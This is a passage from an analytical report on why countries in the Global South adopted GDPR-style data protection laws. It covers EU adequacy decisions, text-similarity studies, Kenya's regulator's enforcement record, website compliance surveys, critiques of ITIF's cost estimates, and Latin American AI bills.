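The adequacy route best fits the market access explanation, but few countries get an adequacy decision. *Digital Trade, Data Protection and the EU Adequacy Club* (Ferracane, Hoekman and colleagues, 2025) lists 17 decisions between 2000 and 2023. Three covered successive arrangements with the United States, and several went to tiny territories such as Guernsey and the Faroe Islands. Ayesha Bhatti's *How the Brussels Effect Hinders Innovation in the Global South*, written for the US think tank ITIF in January 2026, counts only Argentina and Uruguay among the recipients in the Global South.

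Copying the GDPR isn't enough to get an adequacy decision and isn't always necessary. The United States obtained its arrangements without a general data protection law, and the Commission openly considers its overall political relationship with a country. According to *EU adequacy assessments* (2025), an article in the *Common Market Law Review*, trade considerations once led the Commission to approve countries that fell short of EU standards. Its criteria are stricter now, but it still applies them inconsistently.

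Cameroon, Ethiopia and Malawi all gained new data protection laws in the second half of 2024, when no country in sub-Saharan Africa had an EU adequacy decision. A lawmaker in a small African country could have concluded that the odds of getting one were poor. The three governments may have hoped to be the first, but the prospect of adequacy can hardly be the whole explanation for their laws.

Restrictions on exporting personal data are a popular piece of evidence, but they don't settle whether market access was the cause. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* cites a 2012 study in which 28 of 33 data privacy laws had such restrictions, and treats this as a sign that countries went further than trade with the EU required. But when the EU assesses a country's adequacy, it also checks what happens to Europeans' data that is sent on to a third country. The European Data Protection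 Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, asked for more clarity on this point when it reviewed Brazil. A government that wanted adequacy would therefore also have good reason to restrict exports.

There is little evidence that trade agreements spread data protection law. Ferracane and colleagues include trade agreements with binding data protection clauses in their model and find much higher digital trade between the countries that sign them, but this doesn't show that the clauses led any country to pass a law. The EU's agreement with Mercosur, the South American trade bloc, is too recent to explain Brazil's 2018 law, although negotiations were long under way by then.

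Exporters would lobby for EU-style rules at home only if they already followed those rules there. *Global Web, Local Privacy* (2026) suggests that many companies don't. Its researchers visited 525 popular websites from several countries and counted the connections to trackers, the services that record what people do online. The sites made 50.5% fewer of these connections when visited from Germany and Spain than from countries outside the EU. Only 28% of the sites showed a cookie banner in every country, while many others showed one mainly to visitors from the EU.

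A company that protects only its European visitors has a reason to oppose a similar law at home, because it would have to pay to protect visitors there too. The 28% that extend the protection to other visitors would lose little and might welcome the burden on their rivals. Cookie banners are a hard test of whether companies' support helps the law spread, because a website can limit them to Europe as easily as it can limit a chatbot notice. Exporters that had to change how they store and process data may have been more supportive of a home law.

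European help with data protection sometimes had an openly commercial purpose. The Ibero-American Data Protection Network, founded in 2003, brings together regulators from Latin America, Spain and Portugal, with Spain in a leading role. Carrillo and Jackson report that the network's agenda for 2015 to 2018 included promoting the European model in Latin America because this would benefit Spanish companies that wanted to transfer data there. One motive was therefore Spain's access to Latin American markets, rather than Latin America's access to European ones. Almost all the Latin American members have a data protection authority, but this may be partly because countries that already favoured the European approach were more likely to join.

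Convention 108 is a 1981 treaty of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, and countries outside Europe can join it. Uruguay did so in 2013, Mexico in 2018 and Argentina by 2019. Carrillo and Jackson see reason to think that joining is a step towards adequacy. But the Commission had already recognised Argentina as adequate in 2003 and Uruguay in 2012, so joining may have been a way for them to keep that status. Mexico joined without an adequacy decision and still had none in January 2026.

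### Do lawmakers copy Europe or each other?

Emulation is hard to see in a single country, but it should show up when researchers compare the texts of many laws. McNicholas and Crum (2024), in *The Political Economy of Data Protection Laws*, a slide presentation, did this with several measures of similarity. The simplest is the Jaccard distance:

distance = 1 − |X ∩ Y| / |X ∪ Y|

X and Y are the sets of short text strings in two laws. The distance is 0 if the laws are identical and 1 if they share no strings. If each law contains 1,000 different strings and they have 400 in common, there are 1,600 different strings altogether and the distance is 1 − 400/1,600, or 0.75. The other main measure, the cosine distance, also runs from 0 to 1 but takes into account how often each string occurs.

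These numbers mean little by themselves, so McNicholas and Crum calibrated them on pairs of texts whose relationship historians already know.

| Pair of texts | Jaccard distance | Cosine distance |
|---|---|---|
| India's Companies Act of 1956 and Britain's of 1948, a known copy | 0.541 | 0.147 |
| Singapore's corporate governance code of 2001 and Britain's of 2000 | 0.632 | 0.162 |
| US Copyright Act of 1790 and Britain's Statute of Anne of 1710 | 0.768 | 0.420 |
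| Average pair of data protection laws | 0.752 | 0.386 |
| Unrelated US and German tax rules | 0.926 | 0.795 |

The average pair of data protection laws is thus about as similar as the first American copyright act was to its British model, which suggests clear influence but falls well short of copying. Near-copies exist, but their share depends heavily on the measure. By Jaccard distance, 14% of pairs are near-copies, compared with only 1.4% by cosine distance.

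McNicholas and Crum find that regional grouping is more common than direct copying of the Directive or the GDPR. This fits poorly with the market access explanation, because they expect economic pressure to produce the closest convergence, and a government that wants the Commission's approval should stay near the Commission's text. Instead, national laws differ in their details. Zimbabwe's law accepts implied consent as a ground for using someone's data, while the GDPR requires unambiguous consent. Zambia's law requires impact assessments in much the same cases as the GDPR, but neighbouring Zimbabwe's doesn't require them at all.

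They also find it more likely that lawmakers imitate other countries' texts than that they learn from those countries' results. The most similar pairs of data protection laws are only 3.5 years apart on average, compared with at least 28 years for bills of rights with a shared legal origin. The shorter gap gives a parliament little time to find out whether another country's law works.

McNicholas and Crum's other argument for imitation is weaker. They find that pauses in the adoption of data protection laws make up only 13.5% of the period, or about seven years out of 52, and read this as a sign that countries did not wait for results. But with 148 countries in their data, at least one will pass a law in almost any year, even if each parliament considers it for a decade.

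Text comparison can't reveal motives either. Zambia's government, for example, could copy a neighbour's law because it wanted to reassure European customers and the neighbour's version was easier to adapt. The direct test of market access would compare the date of each country's law with that country's dependence on EU trade, after allowing for wealth, region and type of government. Neither McNicholas and Crum nor Carrillo and Jackson attempts this, so their findings make emulation likely without ruling out commercial motives.

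### Where the 14 percent figure comes from

If governments copied European law for the sake of trade, it matters how much trade they stood to gain. ITIF's 2026 report and *Form Over Substance*, an essay by Hertz, a student at the University of Cape Town, both use the figure that adequacy raises digital trade by up to 14%.

The source is Ferracane, Hoekman and colleagues' *Digital Trade, Data Protection and EU Adequacy Decisions* (2023), which put the increase at 6% to 14% and found that the EU's arrangement with the United States drove most of it. ITIF's article on the study, *Unlocking EU Global Digital Trade* (2023), stressed that adequacy decisions affect the EU's digital trade only if data flows to the United States. The 2026 report leaves out this condition.

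The 2025 revision by Ferracane and colleagues uses trade data from 1995 to 2020 and covers 14 adequacy decisions. It relies on a gravity model, the standard tool for explaining how much pairs of countries trade. The model controls for anything that affected a country's trade with all its partners in a given year, any permanent feature of the pair, such as distance, and any steady trend in the pair's trade. An adequacy decision therefore counts as having an effect only if trade between the EU and that country rises above its trend after the decision.

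They ran this in two ways, with different results:

- In total digital trade, the arrangements with the United States raised trade by about 7%. The decisions for all other countries had no detectable effect.
- In digital trade compared with other trade, the decisions for countries other than the United States were associated with an increase of 7% to 9%.

The second result shows only that digital exports did better than other exports, which could happen even if a country sold no more digital services than before and its other exports fell. The result also disappears when Ferracane and colleagues widen their definition of digital trade from electronics, telecoms, media and IT to include services such as finance, health and education.

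Adequacy may bring a further benefit, because countries that have it can pass Europeans' data to one another. Ferracane, Hoekman and colleagues find this "club effect" in the published version of *Digital trade, data protection and the EU adequacy club* (2026), but only to the extent that the United States belongs to the club. The EU's highest court struck down the arrangement with the United States in 2015 and again in 2020, and the current one dates from 2023. Part of the benefit to a member in the Global South therefore depends on a dispute between the EU and the United States in which it has no say.

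The evidence for the Global South comes from Argentina alone, because the trade data don't include Uruguay and Brazil's decision is too recent. Ferracane and colleagues built an artificial Argentina from other Spanish-speaking Latin American countries, weighted to match the real one before it received adequacy in 2003, and compared the two afterwards. The real Argentina's total digital trade was no higher. Its trade with other adequate countries rose, and its trade with the United States fell behind. The comparison rests on only a few years before 2003, so it is far from conclusive, but it doesn't support the idea that adequacy increased Argentina's total digital trade.

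Brazil and Kenya passed their laws in 2018 and 2019, before anyone had published the 14% figure, so they could not have been acting on it. A government can still pursue a benefit that turns out to be small.

### Brazil, Kenya, Argentina and Uruguay

Brazil's 1988 constitution was the first in Latin America to include habeas data, the right to see and correct the records that others hold about you. But Brazil had no general data protection law until August 2018, three months after the GDPR began to apply. Carrillo and Jackson write that the law openly aimed to meet the European standard and followed the GDPR in both structure and content. According to the US think tank CEPA, people discussing the original bill cited the GDPR as a model.

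Brazil's copy of the GDPR had gaps that a country seeking an adequacy decision would have wanted to avoid. Brazil placed its data protection authority inside the executive branch, although the GDPR requires an independent one. Its law also differed from the GDPR on fines, breach reporting and the legal grounds for using data. By September 2025, the European Commission was citing the authority's independence in Brazil's favour in a draft adequacy decision. The prospect of adequacy may have helped bring about that change, but the dates alone don't prove it.

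The process then moved quickly. According to MediaLaws' *Brazil and EU mutual adequacy decisions*, the European Data Protection Board asked for more detail, especially on the government's access to personal data, and the Commission added it. The Commission adopted the decision on 26 January 2026, and Brazil adopted a matching one for the EU the next day, according to White & Case's *Mutual adequacy between the EU and Brazil*. Companies can now send personal data in both directions without standard contract clauses. Brazilian companies had been subject to a GDPR-style law for more than five years before they got this benefit, so adequacy looks more like a long-term hope than a bargain legislators struck in 2018.

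Kenya's Data Protection Act of 2019 is an example of the drafting route. ITIF reports that the EU actively supported the bill and later presented it as a model of GDPR-inspired reform. CEPA thinks the wish to join the EU market probably inspired the law. That is a plausible guess, but the influence of market access is difficult to separate from that of the EU's help, since the same European officials could offer both advice and the prospect of trade. As of January 2026, the EU had not recognised data protection in Kenya or any other country in sub-Saharan Africa as adequate.

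ITIF criticises Kenya for borrowing from the GDPR when an African alternative existed, the African Union's Convention on Cyber Security and Personal Data Protection, adopted in 2014 and usually called the Malabo Convention. The criticism is unfair in one respect, because the convention came into force only in June 2023, nearly four years after Kenya's 2019 act. Kenya could have used it as a guide, but it bound nobody at the time, and Kenya would have needed a national law to give it effect anyway.

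Argentina began much earlier, adding habeas data to its constitution in 1994 and passing a general data protection law in 2000 that closely followed the 1995 Directive. The Commission made its first adequacy decisions only that year, so Argentina had no earlier recipient to imitate, though the adequacy rule was already in the Directive. Argentina received its own adequacy decision in 2003.

Argentina's effort to keep its adequacy decision has been less impressive. In 2018 President Mauricio Macri proposed a bill with nearly all the GDPR's new elements, partly to preserve the decision, but it lapsed in 2020. Carrillo and Jackson considered a new law "merely a question of time". CEPA's entries, which run into 2025, include further proposals but no new law. Argentina has still kept the decision, under an act from 2000 that doesn't require impact assessments. If the threat of losing access were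 strong, Congress would probably have passed a new law by now.

Uruguay responded more diligently. It passed its law in 2008, gained EU adequacy status in 2012 and became the first country outside Europe to join Convention 108 a year later. In 2018 it added breach notification, impact assessments and data protection officers, but left out data portability, the right to be forgotten and tougher penalties. Of the four countries, Uruguay fits the market access explanation best, though even its legislators adopted the European rules selectively.

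### The charge of regulatory imperialism

ITIF calls the spread of these laws "regulatory imperialism". It argues that the GDPR binds foreign companies directly, and that the Commission alone decides which countries get free data flows, by comparing their laws with the EU's and issuing "adequacy decisions". In ITIF's view, countries that depend on Europe are in no position to refuse, so they end up with rules they had no part in writing, and most never get an adequacy decision. As examples of this dependence, ITIF puts the EU's share of South Africa's e-commerce trade at 40% and points to EU investment in Kenya's digital economy. It also quotes Charles Michel, then president of the European Council, who said that the EU's strength "is anchored in our prosperity, our economic power".

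Michael Pisa, writing for the OECD in 2021, observed that low- and middle-income countries have mostly had no place in debates on data policy and little leverage over the rules for cross-border data flows. Hertz adds that the Commission gives little explanation for delays or refusals, so a country can't tell what it still has to change.

Coercion is a stronger claim, and ITIF supports it mainly by showing that countries with EU-style laws also have trade and investment ties with the EU. ITIF is more cautious about whether those ties caused the copying, which it calls "in part, likely driven" by them. If the EU almost never gives the reward, it is also odd that governments keep changing their laws to get it. The promise may have been enough in 2010, but it should have become less persuasive as Kenya and South Africa did not receive the reward.

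Countries' different responses also suggest that governments had a choice. Panama took little from the GDPR, and El Salvador's president, Nayib Bukele, vetoed a data protection law in 2021. India's 2023 act gives the government wide exemptions, according to CEPA. The European Commission examines public authorities' access to data before it grants adequacy, so a government writing its law to satisfy Brussels would be unlikely to include such exemptions. Some of the demand for these laws also came from within the countries. Pisa found that growing worries about the misuse of data helped speed up adoption in poorer countries, and civil society groups in Guatemala and Honduras pressed for European-style laws.

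The ITIF report lists Brazil with India, Kenya and South Africa as countries that copied the GDPR and got nothing in return. It is wrong about Brazil, because the Commission adopted Brazil's adequacy decision on 26 January 2026, the day the report appeared. The Commission announced the decision only the next day, but the draft had been public since September 2025. The mistake doesn't undermine ITIF's broader complaint that the EU saves adequacy for its major trading partners, because Brazil is one of them and Kenya isn't.

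South Africa is a weaker example than it looks. Hertz writes that the country modelled its data protection act on GDPR principles and still received no adequacy decision. But South Africa passed that act in 2013, three years before the EU adopted the GDPR, so any European model must have been the 1995 Directive or an early draft of the GDPR. Hertz also concedes that it would be "reductive" to see the EU's approach as purely imperial, since it also reflects a legitimate commitment to protecting personal data. He further accepts that the EU can't ignore whether a country's regulator functions when it assesses adequacy.

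Some governments have copied not only the EU's data protection rules but also its use of data transfer restrictions to put pressure on other countries. Japan keeps its own list of countries to which Japanese data can flow, and China's 2021 law restricts transfers to countries with weaker protection. In January 2026, Brazil declared the EU's data protection adequate under Brazilian law, and its regulator will review that finding within four years. Brazil's market is large enough for European companies to care about the result. Most governments in the Global South could pass the same clause but would have far less bargaining power.

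## Did the copied data protection laws change what organisations do?

Whatever a parliament's reasons for copying European data protection law, passing it changed only the written law. A copied law can take effect at five levels, and it can stall at any of them.

| Level | What has to happen | What would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Text | Parliament passes the rules | The statute |
| Institution | The government sets up an authority with staff and money | Start date, headcount, budget |
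| Enforcement | The authority investigates, gives orders and fines | Decisions issued, fines collected |
| Conduct | Organisations handle personal data differently | Measurements of what websites, apps and companies do |
| Outcome for people | Individuals suffer less harm, or get redress for it | Compensation, fewer abuses |

Paper compliance means that a country has passed a data protection law, and may have set up an authority to enforce it, but organisations have not changed how they handle data. A company can also comply only on paper, by publishing a privacy policy and handling data as before. Organisations usually change their conduct after both the law and the authority are in place, but a cautious bank may do so as soon as the law passes, years before any authority could punish it.

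Egypt passed its law in 2020 and still had no data protection authority in 2022, mostly for lack of money and expertise, according to ITIF. India's 2023 act provides for one central board with no state offices, and ITIF estimates that the board would have to supervise about 600 million entities. Cape Verde has a working authority, but in 2022 it approved more than 1,300 transfers of data abroad and fined nobody. ITIF thinks the authority used its small budget sensibly but that the approvals are a waste. The number of approvals doesn't show whether anyone checked what happened to the data after it left the country.

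### Kenya's enforcement record

Kenya's public records make it possible to follow a copied law through most of the levels. Parliament passed the Data Protection Act in 2019, and the Office of the Data Protection Commissioner (ODPC) started work in November 2020. The *Report of the Auditor-General on Office of the Data Protection Commissioner* lists a budget of KSh 860.3 million, about $6.7 million, for the year to June 2025. The auditor notes that two employees with disabilities made up about 2% of the workforce, which implies a staff of roughly 100. ITIF cites a "resource gap" of 76%, but that figure compares the office's funding with the ambitions of its own strategic plan.

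The yearly figures below come from the ODPC's annual report, which is included in the auditor's report. Commissioner Immaculate Kassait announced the totals in January 2026, as reported in Capital Business' *ODPC issues 184 compensation orders to data protection complainants* (2026).

| | Year to June 2025 | Total by January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Complaints received | 2,071 | 9,061 |
| Formal decisions on complaints | 101 | 357 |
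| Enforcement notices | 53 | 134 |
| Penalty notices | 7 | 20 |
| Organisations registered | 6,965 | more than 15,000 |

The ODPC says it resolved 1,988 of the year's complaints, but it issued only 101 formal decisions. Some of the others probably fell outside its remit, which it checks before investigating.

The yearly figures need some care, because a table in the same annual report gives 20 penalty notices for the year instead of seven. The figure of 20 can't be right, because seven months later the Office of the Data Protection Commissioner (ODPC) counted only 20 in its whole history, and it had issued several before the year began. The ODPC's *Global Awards Entry Form 2025* (2025), its application for an international prize, links to five penalty announcements that were on its website by February 2024. The auditor's opinion covers the accounts but not these performance figures.

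Three of those five penalty notices totalled KSh 9,375,000. According to the accounts, the ODPC received no fines in the year to June 2024 and KSh 754,454 in the year to June 2025. Some companies may have appealed, and others may still owe the money. Over the same year, organisations paid the ODPC KSh 57.2 million in registration fees, about 76 times what it received in fines.

Even when a company pays a Kenyan fine in full, the amount is small by European standards. Capital Business reports a maximum of KSh 5 million, or about $39,000, while the GDPR allows up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Kenya adopted the European rules without the large penalties that make a big company's board pay attention to them.

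Registration is the part of the system most likely to produce compliance only on paper. Organisations that handle personal data have to register, and Capital Business describes the certificates as "signalling adherence to data protection requirements", but a certificate mainly shows that an organisation applied and paid. Capital FM's *ODPC gives data handlers 14 days to renew expired certificates* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the commissioner gave organisations with expired certificates 14 days to renew them. Inspections, which could show how an organisation handles data, are much rarer. The ODPC counted 46 audits and inspections in the year to June 2025, missing its target of 50 because some private companies couldn't afford the accredited auditors.

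The ODPC's own reporting has a similar weakness. One of its targets for the year was to ratify international conventions and obtain an adequacy decision. It recorded this target as 100% achieved because it had sent the Cabinet a memo, which was still awaiting approval. In November 2026 Kassait, who was leaving after six years, listed ratifying the African Union's Malabo Convention among the unfinished work, according to allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026).

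Kassait recalled that when the ODPC first wrote to organisations, some replied by asking, "Who are you?" In the year to June 2025, the ODPC spent KSh 149.3 million on advertising, printing and awareness campaigns, KSh 42.1 million on investigations and enforcement, and KSh 47.2 million on compliance and inspection, with salaries counted separately. That balance is defensible for a new law that few people knew about, though less so each year.

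The ODPC has so far mostly given advice on AI, including guidance on acceptable uses, responsibilities and practices to avoid. Kassait doubts that companies tell people when reusing their data to train AI, and she calls negotiations with foreign technology companies "lopsided" because Kenya depends on their infrastructure.

### Brazil, Nigeria and South Africa

Brazil's National Data Protection Authority (ANPD) has gone further on AI. In July 2024 it ordered Meta to stop using Brazilians' public posts on Facebook and Instagram to train generative AI, and threatened a fine of R$50,000 a day. It lifted the order at the end of August, after Meta agreed to notify users and give them a simpler way to object.

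Meta had already paused the same plan in the EU that June at the Irish regulator's request, but not in Brazil. The de facto effect therefore failed to protect Brazilian users, who got better notice only after an authority used its powers under Brazil's own GDPR-style law. That law changed what Meta did, although Meta could still train on the posts of anyone who didn't object. The outcome also depended on Brazil's size. A country with a million Facebook users could issue the same order, but Meta might find it easier to withdraw the feature than to negotiate.

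The ANPD has been less severe with smaller companies. Its first fine, in July 2023, was R$14,400 for a small telecoms firm. While Brazil's AI bill waits in the Chamber of Deputies, the ANPD also runs a regulatory sandbox where companies test AI products under its supervision. TozziniFreire's *Without A Legal Framework, ANPD And Sectoral Regulators Advance AI Regulation* (2026) describes the first cycle, which began in March 2026 with three companies. One works on the security of AI agents, another on railway management and the third on a medical system. The medical company has health professionals assess its model, and the railway company replaces identifying details with codes. These safeguards are useful, but the first report, from July 2026, deals mainly with setting up the tests. One finding was that the companies and their university partner should communicate better.

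Nigeria's Data Protection Commission, which got its present powers from a 2023 act, imposed a much larger penalty on the same company, fining Meta $32.8 million in February 2025, partly over behavioural advertising. Meta challenged the decision in court, and the two sides settled later that year. Such a fine shows that the authority is willing to act, but its effect on users depends on what the company agrees to change.

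South Africa's Information Regulator has existed since December 2016, but it couldn't enforce the main duties of the data protection act until July 2021, eight years after parliament passed the act. It issued its first fine, of R5 million, in July 2023 to the Department of Justice, which had failed to comply with an order that followed a data breach. Fining a government department shows some independence, though the fine mostly moves public money from one budget to another.

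### What websites disclose and what they do

Counts of decisions give little information about the many organisations that never deal with the regulator, so researchers have started to check samples of websites. *Evaluating PDPL Compliance in E-Commerce Websites* (Alashwali and Alhuzali, 2026) examined 100 online shops operating in Saudi Arabia. Saudi Arabia is a high-income country and so lies outside the Global South, but its data protection law, which has applied in full since 2024, gives people similar rights to those in the GDPR.

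They collected the sites in June 2025 through Google searches in English and Arabic from a device in Saudi Arabia. They checked by hand that each one worked, sold things and had a user login. They then looked for a privacy policy and for four items in it: how long the shop keeps personal data, the right to have it destroyed, the right to a copy, and a way to complain.

- 31% of the sites declared all four items.
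- 29% declared some of them.
- 31% had a policy that mentioned none of them.
- 9% had no policy.

Even among the policies that mentioned destruction, copies or complaints, more than 80% gave no deadline for answering a request, so a customer who asked a shop for her data could not tell from its policy when to expect a reply.

Alashwali and Alhuzali classed 60% of the sites at the top of the search results as non-compliant, and 70% of those on local e-commerce hosting platforms. Both rates were significantly higher than for other sites. If many small shops use whatever policy page their platform provides, which seems likely, a regulator with few staff would fix more policies by persuading a handful of platforms to supply a proper template than by inspecting the shops one by one.

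Alashwali and Alhuzali also cite an earlier study in which Showail and colleagues examined 66 mobile apps for pilgrims to Mecca and Medina. Between 18.2% and 33.3% of the apps met the requirements on users' rights, such as the rights to object to the use of their data or to delete it.

Both studies mostly test the first step, whether an organisation says the right things. A shop could declare all four items and never delete anyone's data. Comparing a policy with the site's behaviour is a stronger test. Mohamed, Dare and colleagues (2021), at Carnegie Mellon University's Rwandan campus, did this in *State of Security and Privacy Practices of Top Websites*. They recorded the third-party trackers on 169 popular websites in Kenya, Uganda, Tanzania, Rwanda, Burundi and South Sudan, then searched the privacy policies for the names of those trackers.

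Three quarters of the sites had a privacy policy, but the policies disclosed only 16% of the third parties that tracked visitors. Most of the trackers served advertising and belonged to companies outside the region, with Google the most common. The average policy took about 12 minutes to read and required a university graduate's reading skills.

This is weak evidence about the effect of copied laws, because only Kenya and Uganda had passed one at the time and Kenya's regulator had barely started work. It is more useful as a baseline, because Rwanda and Tanzania have since passed laws. A researcher could repeat the measurement and see whether disclosure improved more in those two countries than in Burundi or South Sudan. Mohamed and colleagues visited the sites only from Rwanda and assumed that visitors in the other countries would see the same trackers. A repeat study couldn't assume this,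 because many sites treat visitors differently by location.

There is even less evidence from Southeast Asia. One Indonesian study that Alashwali and Alhuzali cite compared three privacy policies with the country's data protection law to test language models. Such models could make larger surveys affordable. In the Saudi study, OpenAI's GPT-5 agreed with the human analysts more than 80% of the time on three of four basic questions, and it sometimes found statements in very long policies that the humans had missed. A regulator in Nairobi could therefore use a model to screen thousands of policies, but it would be just as cheap for a company to have a model write a policy that passes.

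### How well Europe follows its own law

Many European organisations don't follow the GDPR closely, so these results look less bad than they otherwise would. *The Privacy Policy Landscape After the GDPR* (Linden, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2018) compared 6,278 English-language privacy policies from before and after the law began to apply. About half came from popular sites in EU countries and the rest from popular sites worldwide, with a few hundred in both groups.

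| Change after the GDPR | EU set | Global set |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in words | +35% | +25% |
| Coverage of how long the site keeps data | +52% | +31% |
| Policies that improved on the compliance tests | 15.1% | 10.7% |
| Policies that got worse on them | 10.3% | 7.1% |

The two compliance rows are averages over seven tests based on guidance from the UK's data protection regulator. They imply that about three quarters of the EU policies did not change on a typical test, and that some got worse. Linden and colleagues concluded that many policies still missed key requirements, and that some companies covered more topics by being vaguer about each. They also found that the GDPR affected policies outside the EU, but "global" here means popular English-language sites, so the finding can't be applied to shops in Jakarta or Lagos.

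A simpler comparison is the share of sites with any privacy policy at all. Degeling and colleagues, in another study from the same period, found that this share had risen by 4.9 percentage points among popular EU sites, to about 85% by May 2018. That is lower than the 91% among the Saudi shops and not far above the 75% in East Africa. The samples are too different to rank, but publishing a policy is not unique to European sites.

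There is better evidence that the GDPR changed what European companies do with data. The tracker counts in *Global Web, Local Privacy* show that popular websites track visitors from Germany and Spain much less than visitors from outside the EU. ITIF also cites a study in which EU firms, after the GDPR, stored 26% less data and processed 15% less than US firms. ITIF lists this as damage to innovation, but it is also roughly what the law intended, since the GDPR requires organisations to collect no more personal data than they need. It is debatable whether the gain was worth the loss, but these figures make it hard to argue that the law produced only documents in Europe.

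Researchers in Europe also disagree about how to measure success. Li, Li and colleagues (2023) reviewed empirical studies from 1995 to March 2022 in *Mapping the Empirical Evidence of the GDPR's (In-)Effectiveness* and found them scattered and poorly coordinated. The European Commission had declared the GDPR an overall success after two years, citing a survey of public awareness and counts of regulators' actions. Critics pointed to the number of resolved cases and the amount of fines. Li and colleagues consider such measures partial because they show little about how the law's mechanisms work. The same objection applies to Kenya's 9,061 complaints, which could reflect widespread abuse, good publicity or both.

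### What people got out of it

In Kenya, individuals have recently received much more in compensation than the regulator, the ODPC, has received in fines. The ODPC had issued 184 compensation orders by January 2026, and TechTrendsKE's *How personal data started costing real money* reports that people whose data rights had been violated received more than KSh 30 million in 2025. That is about 40 times what the ODPC received in fines in the year to June 2025. Typical cases involved companies that had collected data without clear permission or ignored requests to stop using it.

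Kenya's regulator started awarding compensation itself, a power that did not come from the European model. Under the GDPR, regulators can impose fines, which go to the state, but a person who wants compensation from an unwilling company has to sue. The Kenyan approach suits people who can't afford a lawyer, but the regulator may now lose the power because of a gap in Kenya's act.

The case that exposed the gap began in May 2023, when a woman undressed for an ultrasound scan at a Nutrihealth Solutions clinic and afterwards noticed a camera pointing at the examination table. *Kenyan clinic Nutrihealth wins rehearing of KSh 1.25m CCTV privacy award* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the sonographer told her the camera didn't work, and a doctor then said it monitored the room without recording. The clinic refused to show her or a police officer the footage. Police seized the recorder under a court order,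 but new recordings had overwritten the hour in question.

The ODPC found the clinic liable, awarded her KSh 1.25 million (nearly $10,000) and ordered the clinic to remove the camera. In November 2026 Kenya's High Court set the award aside because the ODPC had decided the complaint without a hearing. The judge added that the act gives victims a right to compensation but doesn't specify who decides whether they suffered damage. The ODPC's power to decide this comes from a 2021 regulation, whose validity the judge left for a separate case. The order to remove the camera still stands, and the complaint goes back to the ODPC in January 2027.

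A GDPR-style right to compensation works in Europe because the text directs claims to the courts. Kenya's act includes the right but doesn't make clear how to claim it, and the regulation that filled this gap may not last. The woman has waited more than three years and has not yet received any money. She has still benefited from the law, because the clinic must keep the camera out of the examination room.

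### Did data rules cut South Africa's output by 9.1%?

Critics say the copied laws imposed heavy costs on poor countries. According to ITIF's 2026 report, restrictions on data flows cut output by 9.1% in South Africa and 7.8% in Indonesia between 2013 and 2018. The report presents these losses among the costs of adopting GDPR-like rules.

The results for South Africa and Indonesia cannot be effects of copied data protection laws, because neither country had such a law in force at the time. South Africa's act passed in 2013, but its main provisions took effect only in July 2020, and enforcement began a year later. Indonesia passed its data protection law in October 2022 and gave organisations two years to comply. That December, Cory, Dascoli and Clay (2022), in *The Cost of Data Localization Policies*, still described Indonesia's restrictive data policies as "coming into effect".

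The figures also don't measure a fall in output. They come from Cory and Dascoli (2021), in *How Barriers to Cross-Border Data Flows Are Spreading Globally*, also an ITIF publication, which estimated this relationship:

ln(output) = θ × (restrictiveness × data intensity) + fixed effects

Restrictiveness is a country's score on an index in the previous year. Data intensity is how much an industry spends on software per worker, using American figures. The fixed effects remove whatever is common to all industries in a country in a given year, or to one industry everywhere. The estimate of θ was −0.073, which Cory and Dascoli read as a 7% loss of output for every extra point on the index. They then multiplied this by the change in each country's score:

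| | Index in 2013 | Index in 2018 | Change | Estimated effect on output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa | 2.17 | 3.47 | +1.30 | −9.1% |
| Indonesia | 2.03 | 3.14 | +1.11 | −7.8% |

The estimates depend almost entirely on the index, which uses the OECD's indicators of how far regulation restricts competition and doesn't measure data law. For 2013 its two components were administrative barriers to start-ups and the opacity of regulation. For 2018, after the OECD changed its indicators, Cory and Dascoli used five others, including the complexity of regulatory procedures and barriers in service sectors. Some of the 1.30 points may therefore reflect the change of components, and the rest could come from licensing rules unrelated to personal data.

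Converting θ to a national loss is also a problem because the fixed effects remove everything that hits a whole economy in a given year. The model can therefore show only that data-heavy industries did worse than other industries in the same country, not how much the country as a whole lost. The data also come from 28 developed OECD members, which include neither South Africa nor Indonesia. Cory and Dascoli acknowledge that the index is only a proxy, but they chose their four example countries partly because the change in the index matched what they already believed about those countries' data restrictions. South Africa's economy grew slowly over those years and Indonesia's grew by about 5% a year, so the "fall" can only mean a shortfall from what the model predicts would have happened.

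Cory and Dascoli distinguish data protection from data localisation, meaning rules that force companies to keep data in the country. They write that many common data protection laws "do not constitute a restriction on digital trade" and that obeying them is an ordinary cost of business. They worry that the GDPR's transfer rules could become so difficult to follow that companies store data in Europe to be safe. But the GDPR does not generally require companies to store data locally, and a country could copy nearly all of it without adding such a requirement.

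Most of ITIF's other evidence on costs comes from Europe, such as an average fall of 8.1% in European firms' profits. A similar law might well hurt a small company in Nairobi more, but if the authority rarely inspects anyone, the company may spend almost nothing on compliance. ITIF says Kenya attracted more than $1 billion of venture capital between 2012 and 2018 and became less competitive after the 2019 act, but it gives no investment figure for the later years, so the two periods can't be compared. It also suggests that the act, along with unclear responsibilities and a lack of resources, probably contributed to the closure of the government's open data site.

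By 2021, according to ITIF, companies in Brazil were buying about $3 billion of privacy technology a year, and 17 Western suppliers had entered a market with four domestic suppliers. Brazilian businesses were evidently spending money on compliance, and much of it may have gone abroad.

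## How closely do Latin American AI bills follow the EU?

Brazilian companies already pay to comply with a European-style law on personal data, and their Congress has been considering a European-style AI law since 2023. Chile and Colombia have similar AI bills. Peru is the only one of the four countries with general AI rules in force. All four texts sort AI uses by risk, as the EU's AI Act does, but they leave out many of the institutions and procedures that support this system in the EU. Chile's government now wants to remove the risk categories from its bill too.

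### What the four texts share with the AI Act

| | Brazil | Chile | Colombia | Peru |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Bill 2338/2023, as the Senate passed it in 2024 | Bill that a Senate committee backed in November 2026 | Bill 043 of 2025, which Bill 025 of 2026 largely repeats | 2025 regulation under a 2023 law |
| Risk levels | Excessive, high, other | Unacceptable, high, limited, no evident risk | Prohibited, high, other | Prohibited, high, other |
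| Some banned uses | Exploiting vulnerabilities, autonomous weapons | Social scoring, harmful manipulation | Social scoring, covert manipulation | Manipulation, mass surveillance without a legal basis |
| Some high-risk uses | Medical diagnosis, border control, recruitment | Education, employment, health, public order | Recruitment, state subsidies, predicting reoffending | Recruitment, education, access to social programmes |
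| Supervisor | Data protection authority with sector regulators | New supervisory structure | Ministry of Science | Digital government secretariat in the prime minister's office |
| Status in early December 2026 | Waiting in the Chamber of Deputies | Government has filed a replacement text | Bill 043 lapsed in June; Bill 025 is before the House | In force since January 2026 |

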